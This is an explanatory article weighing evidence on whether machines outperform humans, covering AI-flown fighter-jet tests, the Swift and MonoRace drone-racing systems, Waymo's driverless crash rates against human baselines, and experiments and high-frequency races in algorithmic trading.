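In September 2023 an AI-controlled jet fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to an Air Force account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Over the programme's 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

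Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials withheld the win-loss record on national security grounds and said only that the AI had "performed well in general". Ryan Hefron, then the DARPA programme manager, argued that asking who won missed the nuance of the tests. That is reasonable for a project meant to find out whether learned software could fly a fighter safely, but the comparison with human pilots remains open. James Valpiani, who commanded the test pilot school, said there was no route to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

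DARPA's programme summary, *ACE*, reports that the flights continued in 2024. That May, Air Force secretary Frank Kendall rode in the jet while the AI pursued another aircraft at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). Tests in 2026 began to address the unrealistic information used in the 2020 trial. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports that the X-62A made 27 automatic interceptions over eight flights, with AI agents using live data from an infrared sensor to find the target. Flying towards a target is much easier than outmanoeuvring one that fights back, but the AI had to rely on what a sensor could detect.

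In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had controlled an F-16 in a related programme called VENOM. The X-62A is a one-off, but the VENOM aircraft are standard F-16s with an added kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. Pilots began test flights in June, and the AI took control about a month later, with pilots aboard to monitor it (Stassis, 2026). DARPA's announcement included no results against human opponents, and Valpiani said that many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it.

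In air combat, machines have beaten expert pilots in a simulator with perfect information. They have also flown dogfighting manoeuvres in real aircraft without the safety pilot having to step in, but public evidence doesn't establish that they can beat good pilots outside a simulator.

### Swift against three champions

Drone racing provides much better evidence because the results are public and the machine has to work out its own position. Pilots steer small four-rotor drones through gates, wearing headsets that show the view from the drone's camera. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced a system called Swift against three champions, using drones of the same weight, shape and propulsion.

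| Pilot | Title | Swift's wins | Swift's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 5 | 4 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time MultiGP International Open World Cup champion | 4 | 3 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss national champion | 6 | 3 |

Swift carried a stereo camera and an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. One neural network located the corners of the gates in the camera images. Swift used those corners and a map of the track to estimate its position. A second network turned this estimate into commands for thrust and rotation, the same commands human pilots give.

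The second network learned in simulation, where it received a reward for moving towards the next gate and keeping that gate in view. Because the simulator didn't match reality exactly, the team also flew the real drone around the track while external cameras recorded its true position. They measured the errors in Swift's position estimates and in the simulator's physics, added those errors to the simulator, and trained the network further. Swift did not use the external cameras during the races.

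Swift won 15 of 25 races. If it had been just as good as the pilots, it would still have won at least 15 about one time in five, so the races alone are weak evidence that it was better. Its times are stronger evidence. Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human race. Over hundreds of laps it was also faster on average and more consistent, although the pilots sometimes chose to fly more slowly.

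Swift's advantage came partly from quicker reactions. It took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into action, against an average of 220 for expert pilots. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 3.6 metres in the extra 180 milliseconds. Swift also had acceleration data, while the pilots couldn't feel their drones move, though their cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's. Swift also flew better lines. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) calculated from the published recordings that its best lap took 5.11 seconds, against 5.19 for the best human lap, even though its top speed was lower.

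The race conditions suited Swift. The track had seven gates inside a volume of 30 by 30 by 8 metres, and Swift's vision relied on the surroundings looking as they had during training. A change of lighting, an example of distribution shift, could cause it to fail. The human pilots had a week to practise and could handle such changes. They could also fly on after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift hadn't learned to do. Of Swift's ten losses, four involved a collision with the opponent, four involved a collision with a gate, and two happened because Swift was slower.

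### How MonoRace works

A race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 was a harder test. The organisers supplied the drones, banned external tracking, and didn't let teams measure the track precisely. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and an inertial measurement unit. A team from Delft University of Technology won with the system described in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, October 2026).

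MonoRace takes 90 images a second. At its top speed of about 28 metres per second, the drone moves more than 30 centimetres between images. The software predicts where the nearest gates should appear and keeps only that part of the image, which saves computing time. A neural network then marks the pixels that belong to a gate. It learned mostly from artificial pictures of gates against varied backgrounds, and from a smaller number of real images that people had labelled.

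The software next draws lines along the edges of each gate and finds the corners where the lines cross. It calculates the camera's position from these corners, using the gates' known size and approximate locations. For instance, a gate looks smaller from farther away and skewed from an angle. Bahnam and colleagues say these calculations depend on known gate positions, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reported that MonoRace had no preloaded map.

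Camera estimates are noisy and arrive too slowly to steer by. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, therefore predicts the drone's position from the inertial sensor and corrects it with each usable image. In one dimension the correction is

x ← x + K × (z − x)

where x is the predicted position, z is the position according to the camera, and K sets how far to trust the camera. If the prediction is 10.0 metres, the camera gives 10.4 and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 10.1. The filter trusts the camera less when the gate is far away or few corners are visible.

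Hard turns and vibration sometimes pushed the accelerometer past its limit, and the false readings caused crashes. The team used a filter that compares the sensor's readings with a physical model of the drone and uses the model's prediction when the two differ too much. The team's race-winning network crashed in two of four flights without this fix and completed all three of its flights with it, though these are very small samples.

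The last step is a small neural network that receives 24 numbers, including the drone's position, speed, orientation and the location of the next gate. It has three layers of 64 units and about 10,000 weights, and sends commands to the four motors 500 times a second. In Swift, the network output a target thrust and rotation, and a conventional controller converted these into motor speeds. MonoRace's network sets the motors directly, which removes a source of delay and unpredictability.

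This network also learned in simulation, over what the team's Guido de Croon told Live Science was something like millions of tries. Its main reward at each moment was the distance it had gained,

r = (previous distance to the gate) − (present distance to the gate)

multiplied by a constant, with penalties for crashing, looking away from the gate or changing the motor commands too sharply. The team varied the simulated drone's drag, motor strength and other properties, in many cases by up to 40 or 50%, so that the network would cope with a real drone that didn't match the model.

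### The Abu Dhabi races

At the 2025 competition on 11 and 12 April, the Delft team beat 13 other AI teams, according to Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*. The team then entered a knockout tournament with both AI and human pilots, flown over two laps of an 11-gate indoor track, and beat three former world champions in a row.

The scoresheet doesn't show MonoRace beating three champions to the finish line. It gives MonoRace's times as 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, but no finishing times for its opponents. For the final, it gives no time for either MonoRace or the pilot, Yuki. MonoRace was probably still faster, because the best times that the semi-finalist Killian Rousseau and Yuki recorded in other heats were 19.71 and 20.74 seconds, though pilots can ease off when an opponent has crashed.

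Speed also reduced reliability. The network that won the time trial for AI teams completed five of its seven flights, while a much slower one completed 88% of its 43. MonoRace also couldn't detect other drones, and in a race between four AI drones it hit another team's drone and finished third.

At the next championship, in January 2026, Minchan Kim, a world champion from South Korea, beat an AI drone 5–4 in a best-of-nine final. The drone was from TII Racing, a team at Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The score was 4–4 when it hit a gate and couldn't recover. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers, reports that TII Racing flew the fastest autonomous lap of the event, 12.032 seconds on a clear track.

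In *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, Dajani (2026) reports that Kim often let the machine lead in the early heats and flew cleanly behind it until it crashed. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said the difference was Kim's ability to recover, and that changes in lighting or disturbed air from a nearby drone could make her team's drone lose control. Kim's win doesn't overturn MonoRace's, since he faced a different team's system, and 5–4 is the closest possible score in such a final.

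In drone racing, the best machines have reached the level of human champions and can probably fly faster than them on a clear, familiar indoor track. They haven't taken a lasting lead over people in races, because they still crash too often and can't keep flying after a crash, as human pilots sometimes can.

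## Do driverless cars crash less than human drivers?

Driverless taxis from Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers on ordinary streets in a few American cities. This evidence is better than the evidence for dogfighting or drone racing because it comes from hundreds of millions of miles of daily use. But it covers only one company, hardly any snow and very few freeway miles, and it is not yet enough to show whether the cars are involved in fewer deaths.

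### From desert races to city taxis

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. DARPA held the 2007 race on the streets of a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic laws among other moving cars. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon won. None of these races had human competitors, so the results don't show how the vehicles compared with human drivers.

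Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and hired leading members of both winning teams. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, later than many in the industry had forecast.

Waymo's taxis are Level 4 vehicles on the driving automation scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself without human supervision, but only under set conditions, such as in a certain area or certain weather. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a news release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, contrasts Level 4 vehicles with Level 2 systems such as Ford's BlueCruise, which need a driver who stays alert and ready to take over. A Level 5 vehicle could drive itself under all conditions, but none exists yet.

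### Sensing, predicting and planning

Waymo's cars rely on detailed maps and on cameras, radar and lidar, as the transport journalist Andrew Hawkins explained in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. A pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. Radar measures speed well, and cameras can read signs and traffic lights. The software works out where the car is by matching the sensor data to the map. Neural networks then pick out other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

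The car also has to predict what these people will do. It uses networks trained on recorded traffic to estimate several possible futures and how likely each one is. The planner compares paths the car could take. In simplified form, it chooses the action a with the lowest expected cost,

C(a) = Σ p(k) × c(a, k)

where p(k) is the probability of future k and c(a, k) is the cost of taking action a if that future happens. The cost covers danger, discomfort and delay.

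Suppose a driverless car is behind a cyclist who is approaching a parked van and has a 10% chance of swerving out. Overtaking carries a penalty of 1 if the cyclist goes straight and 100 if the cyclist swerves, while waiting carries a penalty of 3 either way. The expected penalty for overtaking is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, so the car waits. If the chance of a swerve drops to 1%, the expected penalty falls to about 2 and the car overtakes. A real planner does this for many more road users and paths, and repeats the calculation several times a second. Developers increasingly train one large network to do several of these steps together.

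### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside a human baseline for the same cities. It reports that its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026 and 271.3 million by June.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo, to March 2026 | Human baseline | Waymo, to June 2026 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 0.67 | 3.77 |
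| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Through March, Waymo's cars had about 157 injury crashes, 82% fewer (1 − 0.71/3.91) than the roughly 863 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reduction is also 82% in the June figures. These counts include every crash with a reported injury, regardless of who was at fault or which vehicle the injured person was in.

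The reduction varies a lot by crash type. In the June data, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 expected. A driverless car can avoid running a red light but can do little to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind.

The human baseline needs two main corrections. One is for location, because taxis spend a lot of time in busy districts where everyone crashes more often. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there:

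baseline = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area i) × (human crash rate in area i)

A fair comparison weights human crash rates by where Waymo drives. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If people drive 20% of their miles downtown, their overall rate is 2.8. If Waymo drives 70% of its miles there, its rate should be compared with 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. Waymo can't make the same correction for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by hour. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's taxis do more night driving than other cars, which seems likely, the comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should.

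The other correction is for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so dividing the recorded number by 0.68 gives the estimated total. Without this correction, the March baseline would fall from 3.91 to about 2.66, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 73%. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported airbag crashes, and its reduction there is also 82%, so its advantage doesn't depend on the estimate of unreported injuries.

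### The insurance institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. To account for unreported crashes, it removed minor incidents from the driverless total instead of adding missing crashes to the human total.

The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a car being hit by the arm of a parking gate. They also dropped two with incomplete descriptions, which left 736.

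The three researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. A deployed airbag counted as a "yes". If somebody complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers judged a report unlikely. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577, and counted every "maybe" as a "yes".

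Waymo's cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

The method depends on the researchers' judgement of which incidents were too minor to count. Of the 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars in the final sample, they counted 64 as crashes and excluded 308. If all 372 had counted, Waymo's crash rate would have been almost twice the human rate. But for the two rates to be equal, the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308. That seems unlikely, especially since they counted the doubtful cases as crashes (only 25 of the 64 were a definite "yes").

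The results varied widely between cities:

| City | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and according to its own data, its injury-crash rate there is 84% below the human baseline.

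San Francisco is more puzzling, because Waymo's data to March show a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, one of the largest of any city. The main reason is probably the choice of human drivers to compare Waymo with. Teoh and colleagues used drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, though Waymo then operated mostly in the city itself. They found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.9 after correcting for unreported ones, while Waymo's baseline for San Francisco is 7.25. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two sources nearly agree after the same correction. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on Waymo's adjustment for location. The adjustment is reasonable, but the size of San Francisco's reduction is much less certain than its existence.

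### Objections to the comparison

The human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that it reflects how people actually drive, not how well they could drive. Nobody knows how many miles sober, alert people drive in these cities, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. But to match Waymo, their injury-crash rate would have to be 82% below that of drivers as a whole. The typical sober driver could be that safe only if bad driving accounted for a very large share of crashes, though the most careful sober drivers may well be that safe.

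Better cars also explain only a little of the difference. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. This partly provides the comparison with a modern, well-equipped car that Morris and colleagues wanted. Waymo says no public data would allow a similar comparison with professional taxi drivers.

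Critics also say that Waymo avoids the hardest conditions. Its main cities get little snow, and its published comparison covers only surface streets. Both Waymo and IIHS leave freeways out of the human figures too, so leaving them out doesn't bias the comparison in Waymo's favour. But the results can't be extended to roads or weather that the comparison doesn't include. Freeways are a large omission, since they accounted for 22% of the human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data.

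Waymo's cars can also ask remote staff for help with a confusing scene. Waymo says these employees supply information while the car does the driving. In January 2026, a car that had stopped behind a school bus drove on after a remote employee mistakenly confirmed that no children were present, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. Waymo's crash rate covers the whole service, including its remote staff, so their role hardly matters to passengers. It matters more for claims about machine intelligence, because people may be making some of the hardest judgements. Waymo's safety figures don't include how often its cars need this help.

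The mileage figures come from Waymo, and IIHS used them too. US regulators require companies to report crashes but not miles. A modest error in the mileage wouldn't change the result, though. Waymo's injury-crash rate would equal the human baseline only if its cars had driven about 40 million miles by March 2026, instead of 220.6 million. The crash reports are public, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as it added cars.

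Part of the fall in injuries must also come from something other than driving skill, because driverless taxis often have nobody in them to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, and 25 of those caused only property damage. But empty cars can't account for most of the fall, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell just as much.

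### Why deaths are harder to judge

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. At the time, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same death rate r, the chance that they would drive n miles without a death is about

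e^(−r × n)

To be 95% confident that their rate is no higher, this chance must fall to 5%. That happens when r × n is about 3, so

n = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12½ years to cover 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would have to be based on roughly 96 deaths.

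Waymo's cars have now driven almost 275 million miles, but they have been involved in two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car struck him. Waymo's cars don't appear to have caused either death. But the human death rate includes crashes that a driver couldn't have avoided, so a fair comparison has to count such crashes for Waymo too. After two deaths, the same test would require about 580 million miles.

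The national rate is also a poor match for city streets. In the IIHS data, human drivers had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles on non-freeway roads, which would mean about six over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars have been involved in only two, that is encouraging, but cars with the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles for a statistically sound comparison of deaths.

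Serious injuries are a better guide than deaths for now because they are more common. Waymo's data to June imply that its cars had three crashes involving a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation can only include causes of death that its designers thought of, and driverless cars may introduce new ones.

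### Freeways, schools and floods

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in 2025 and soon had trouble with roadworks. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones near Phoenix six times in April 2026, and that seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between the cones of a lane closure on 18 May. Waymo paused its freeway service that month and then issued a recall in the form of a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to cars failing to recognise the construction zones or giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

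Waymo's cars returned to freeways in July after a fix, but on 5 November three of them entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway driving in its other US markets.

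Hawkins told KJZZ that speed also makes remote help less useful. At 70 miles per hour a car covers about 100 feet every second, so even a short delay in the connection matters.

Waymo said the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Such incidents don't appear in a crash rate, even when they put road workers at risk. So cars can have a low crash rate and still have a dangerous fault that hasn't yet hurt anyone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another such fault, in which cars could slow down but not stop for deep floodwater on faster roads.

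Driving near schools has caused more concern. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a tall vehicle and the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under six before hitting the child. Waymo used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. The estimate may be right about braking, but a careful person might already have been driving more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, both opened investigations.

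Waymo's cars have also passed stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The company updated its software in November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, since most of the known incidents happened after it. Waymo says it has received no citations for passing stopped school buses since March 2026.

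### Other operators

Waymo's results can't be applied to other companies, and most of those companies don't publish enough data for anyone to calculate similar results. Teoh and colleagues found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, a General Motors company, and ten involving Amazon's Zoox, including some with a person supervising. Neither company published the mileage needed to calculate crash rates from these counts.

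Single crashes have affected some companies more than any statistics have. In 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and in 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues say each crash was enough to shut down the company's programme.

In September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how the company had certified that the vehicle met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October. That total excludes miles driven with a safety monitor aboard.

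Tesla's record of 3.11 million miles is too short to tell whether its cars are as safe as Waymo's. A fleet with Waymo's injury-crash rate would have about a one-in-eight chance of driving that far without an injury. Tesla's cars also seem to have driven in easier conditions. Its driverless service operates in limited areas and mostly at low speeds, and the median speed before the crash in its 43 federal robotaxi crash reports was one mile per hour. A fair comparison with human drivers would need their crash rates on the same slow streets and in the same car parks, along with Tesla's full mileage there.

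## Do machines trade better than people?

Computer programs now handle most of the buying and selling on the world's main stock exchanges, but there is much weaker evidence that they decide what to buy better than people do. The yearly profits and losses of programs and people can be compared, but luck affects these results so much that they are harder to interpret than a car's crash rate.

Trading involves three jobs that firms used to give to different people. Investment managers choose what to own. Execution traders make the resulting trades at the best prices they can get. Market makers quote prices at which they will buy from or sell to anyone at any time.

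### Which jobs machines have taken over

Machines have largely taken over execution and quoting. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill write in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (2021) that people on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions in the 1990s and early 2000s, and that markets in shares, currencies and most other major assets are now almost entirely electronic. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the UK government, cited rough estimates that programs carried out about half of the trades on the main European share exchanges and nearly three-quarters on the American ones. At the time, people still dominated markets where a bank and its customer negotiate a price privately.

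An execution program mostly solves a timing problem. If a fund tries to buy a million shares at once, it uses up the cheapest offers and drives up the price it pays. The program therefore splits the order into small pieces. One simple rule is to trade a fixed percentage of the volume the market traded in the last minute.

A quoting program has to estimate what a share is worth. If its estimate is £10.02, it might offer to buy at £10.01 and sell at £10.03, earning 2p on each share it both buys and sells. If it holds too many shares, it lowers both prices to attract buyers. It also has to allow for customers who have better information, usually by widening the gap between its two prices.

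Programs are much cheaper than people, so firms could have replaced people with them even if they didn't trade better. Aquilina and colleagues say that trading costs fell measurably as markets became electronic, which suggests that the programs at least do the job well. But a direct comparison requires people and programs to trade in the same market under the same conditions, and very few researchers have arranged one.

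### How an exchange matches orders

Most large exchanges use a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can all submit orders at any time. The exchange keeps a list of waiting orders, called the order book. It gives priority to the best price, and to the earliest order if prices are equal. Suppose the book is empty and four orders arrive:

| Order | Instruction | What happens |
|---|---|---|
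| 1. Ann | Sell 100 shares at £10.05 or more | Waits |
| 2. Ben | Sell 100 shares at £10.03 or more | Waits, ahead of Ann because his price is lower |
| 3. Cara | Buy 100 shares at £10.00 or less | Waits, because nobody will sell that cheaply |
| 4. Dev | Buy 100 shares at £10.04 or less | Buys Ben's shares at £10.03 |

Dev pays £10.03 because a trade happens at the price of the order that was already waiting. Ann's and Cara's orders remain in the book, 5p apart. The skill is in deciding what price to name and when, since a seller who asks for too much may never find a buyer and one who asks for too little earns less than they could have.

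### The IBM experiment

Four IBM researchers, including Gerald Tesauro, ran the first laboratory contest between people and programs in this kind of auction. Tesauro's backgammon program had led him to suggest trading as a use for machine learning. *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) reports that the programs consistently made significantly larger gains than the people.

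The experiment followed a design that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Each buyer has a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, and traders earn the difference between their limit and the price they trade at. A buyer with a limit of 150p who pays 120p earns 30p. With these limits set, traders don't have to guess what anything is worth, so the experiment tested bargaining rather than investment.

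One of the two programs used recent activity to estimate how likely the market was to accept each possible price. It then chose the price with the highest expected gain. For a buyer, this is

expected gain = (limit − price) × probability that a seller accepts

With a limit of 150p, a bid of 100p that has a 30% chance of success is worth 50 × 0.3 = 15p. A bid of 120p with an 80% chance is worth 30 × 0.8 = 24p, so the program bids 120p. The other program, ZIP ("zero intelligence plus"), used simpler rules to adjust its prices in response to the market.

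According to Foresight, IBM ran six sessions with equal numbers of people and programs. The programs earned an average of 10,381 units, 41% more than the people's 7,358. Foresight also gives each side's efficiency, which is its earnings as a percentage of what it would have earned if every trade had been at the price that balances supply and demand. The people scored 87.6% and the programs 102.6%. A score above 100% is possible because a trader who gets a better price than the balancing one gains at somebody else's expense.

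The researchers slowed the programs to give people a chance to trade with them. In five sessions the programs paused for about a second at a time, but resumed early whenever anyone made an offer or a trade. In the other session they paused for about five seconds and resumed early only for trades. Even so, anyone who could react within a second had an advantage in most of the sessions.

### Later experiments

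Marco De Luca and Dave Cliff of the University of Bristol published the first independent replication ten years later. In *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, they later tested people against a newer program, Adaptive-Aggressive, which did better than the older ones. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) disputed that it was the best program, and *Methods Matter* (2020) reported that a trading program with no intelligence routinely beat AI-based ones. A program can therefore win one of these auctions without doing anything clever.

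A change to the experiment also reversed IBM's result. In the older design, everyone received new trading instructions at the same moment, which rewarded speed. For the Foresight review, De Luca, Cliff and two colleagues ran ten sessions in which instructions arrived gradually over 20 minutes and traders could work on several at once. Each session had six people and six programs. The people were either postgraduate students or finance professionals at a trading conference, where the best performer won an iPad.

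This time the people were more efficient, averaging 95% against 90% for the programs, a statistically significant difference. The programs tended to accept the best available price within two seconds of an instruction. People more often named a price and waited for someone to accept it, which worked better in a slow market. The researchers warned that the result might also be due to the particular schedule of instructions, and they did not conclude that people would beat these programs in real markets.

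*Speed traps* (Peng, Shachat and colleagues, 2020) partly replicated IBM's result when the market had equal numbers of people and programs on each side. In unbalanced markets, and in extreme ones such as monopolies, both people and slowed-down copies of ZIP did better than the fast version. Together, the experiments show that simple programs can out-trade people when quick reactions matter, but not that they are better at bargaining in general.

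### Races to trade on a stale price

In real markets, programs compete at speeds that no person can match. High-frequency trading uses very fast programs to make many trades, often for a tiny profit on each. Some high-frequency firms quote prices, and some try to trade on other traders' outdated quotes before those traders can change them.

Suppose Ann's offer to sell 100 shares at £10.05 is still waiting when a price change in another market shows that the shares are now worth £10.10. Her price is now stale, and anyone who buys the shares makes about £5. Several programs detect the change at once and send orders to buy, while Ann's program tries to cancel her offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the trader whose message arrives first wins, even if the others had the same information and understood it equally well.

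Ordinary market data don't reveal these races because they leave out the traders who lost. Aquilina and colleagues obtained all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so the researchers could see who had arrived too late.

They found about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute, for the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. The races accounted for 22% of trading volume in those shares. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The expert drone pilots in Swift's races took an average of 220 milliseconds to react, at least 22,000 times as long. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after a loser's, but small random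 delays in the exchange's computers reversed their order.

The average race was worth only about £2, and in roughly one in five the winner had lost money based on the price a second later. Six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races were worth a total of about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The wide range is appropriate because the worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one exchange.

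Winning these races is very poor evidence of progress towards general intelligence. Aquilina and colleagues define these opportunities as so "mechanical and obvious" that capturing them is mainly a contest of speed. Much of the winners' advantage comes from microwave links, specialised chips and computers placed close to the exchange. It also depends on the exchange's rules. If the exchange collected orders over a short interval and matched them all together, being a few millionths of a second faster would be worth almost nothing, although the programs would be just as intelligent. Setting good prices takes more judgement, but the races don't measure how well programs do that.

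### Choosing what to own

Choosing investments depends much less on reacting within a second, so it tests judgement better. One way to compare people and programs is to look at hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for wealthy and professional investors. Systematic funds follow fixed rules with little or no daily human intervention, while managers of discretionary funds choose investments themselves.

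Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) found in *Man vs. machine* that funds that trade by computer rules and funds that rely on managers' judgment performed similarly between 1996 and 2014, after adjusting for risk. LeCompte, in *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?*, gives figures for alpha after fees from a 2016 draft of the study, which covered 9,137 funds. Alpha is the part of a fund's return that its exposure to common market risks doesn't explain.

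| Type of fund | Systematic, alpha per year | Discretionary, alpha per year |
|---|---|---|
| Macro (bets on currencies, interest rates and whole markets) | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Equity (company shares) | 1.1% | 1.2% |

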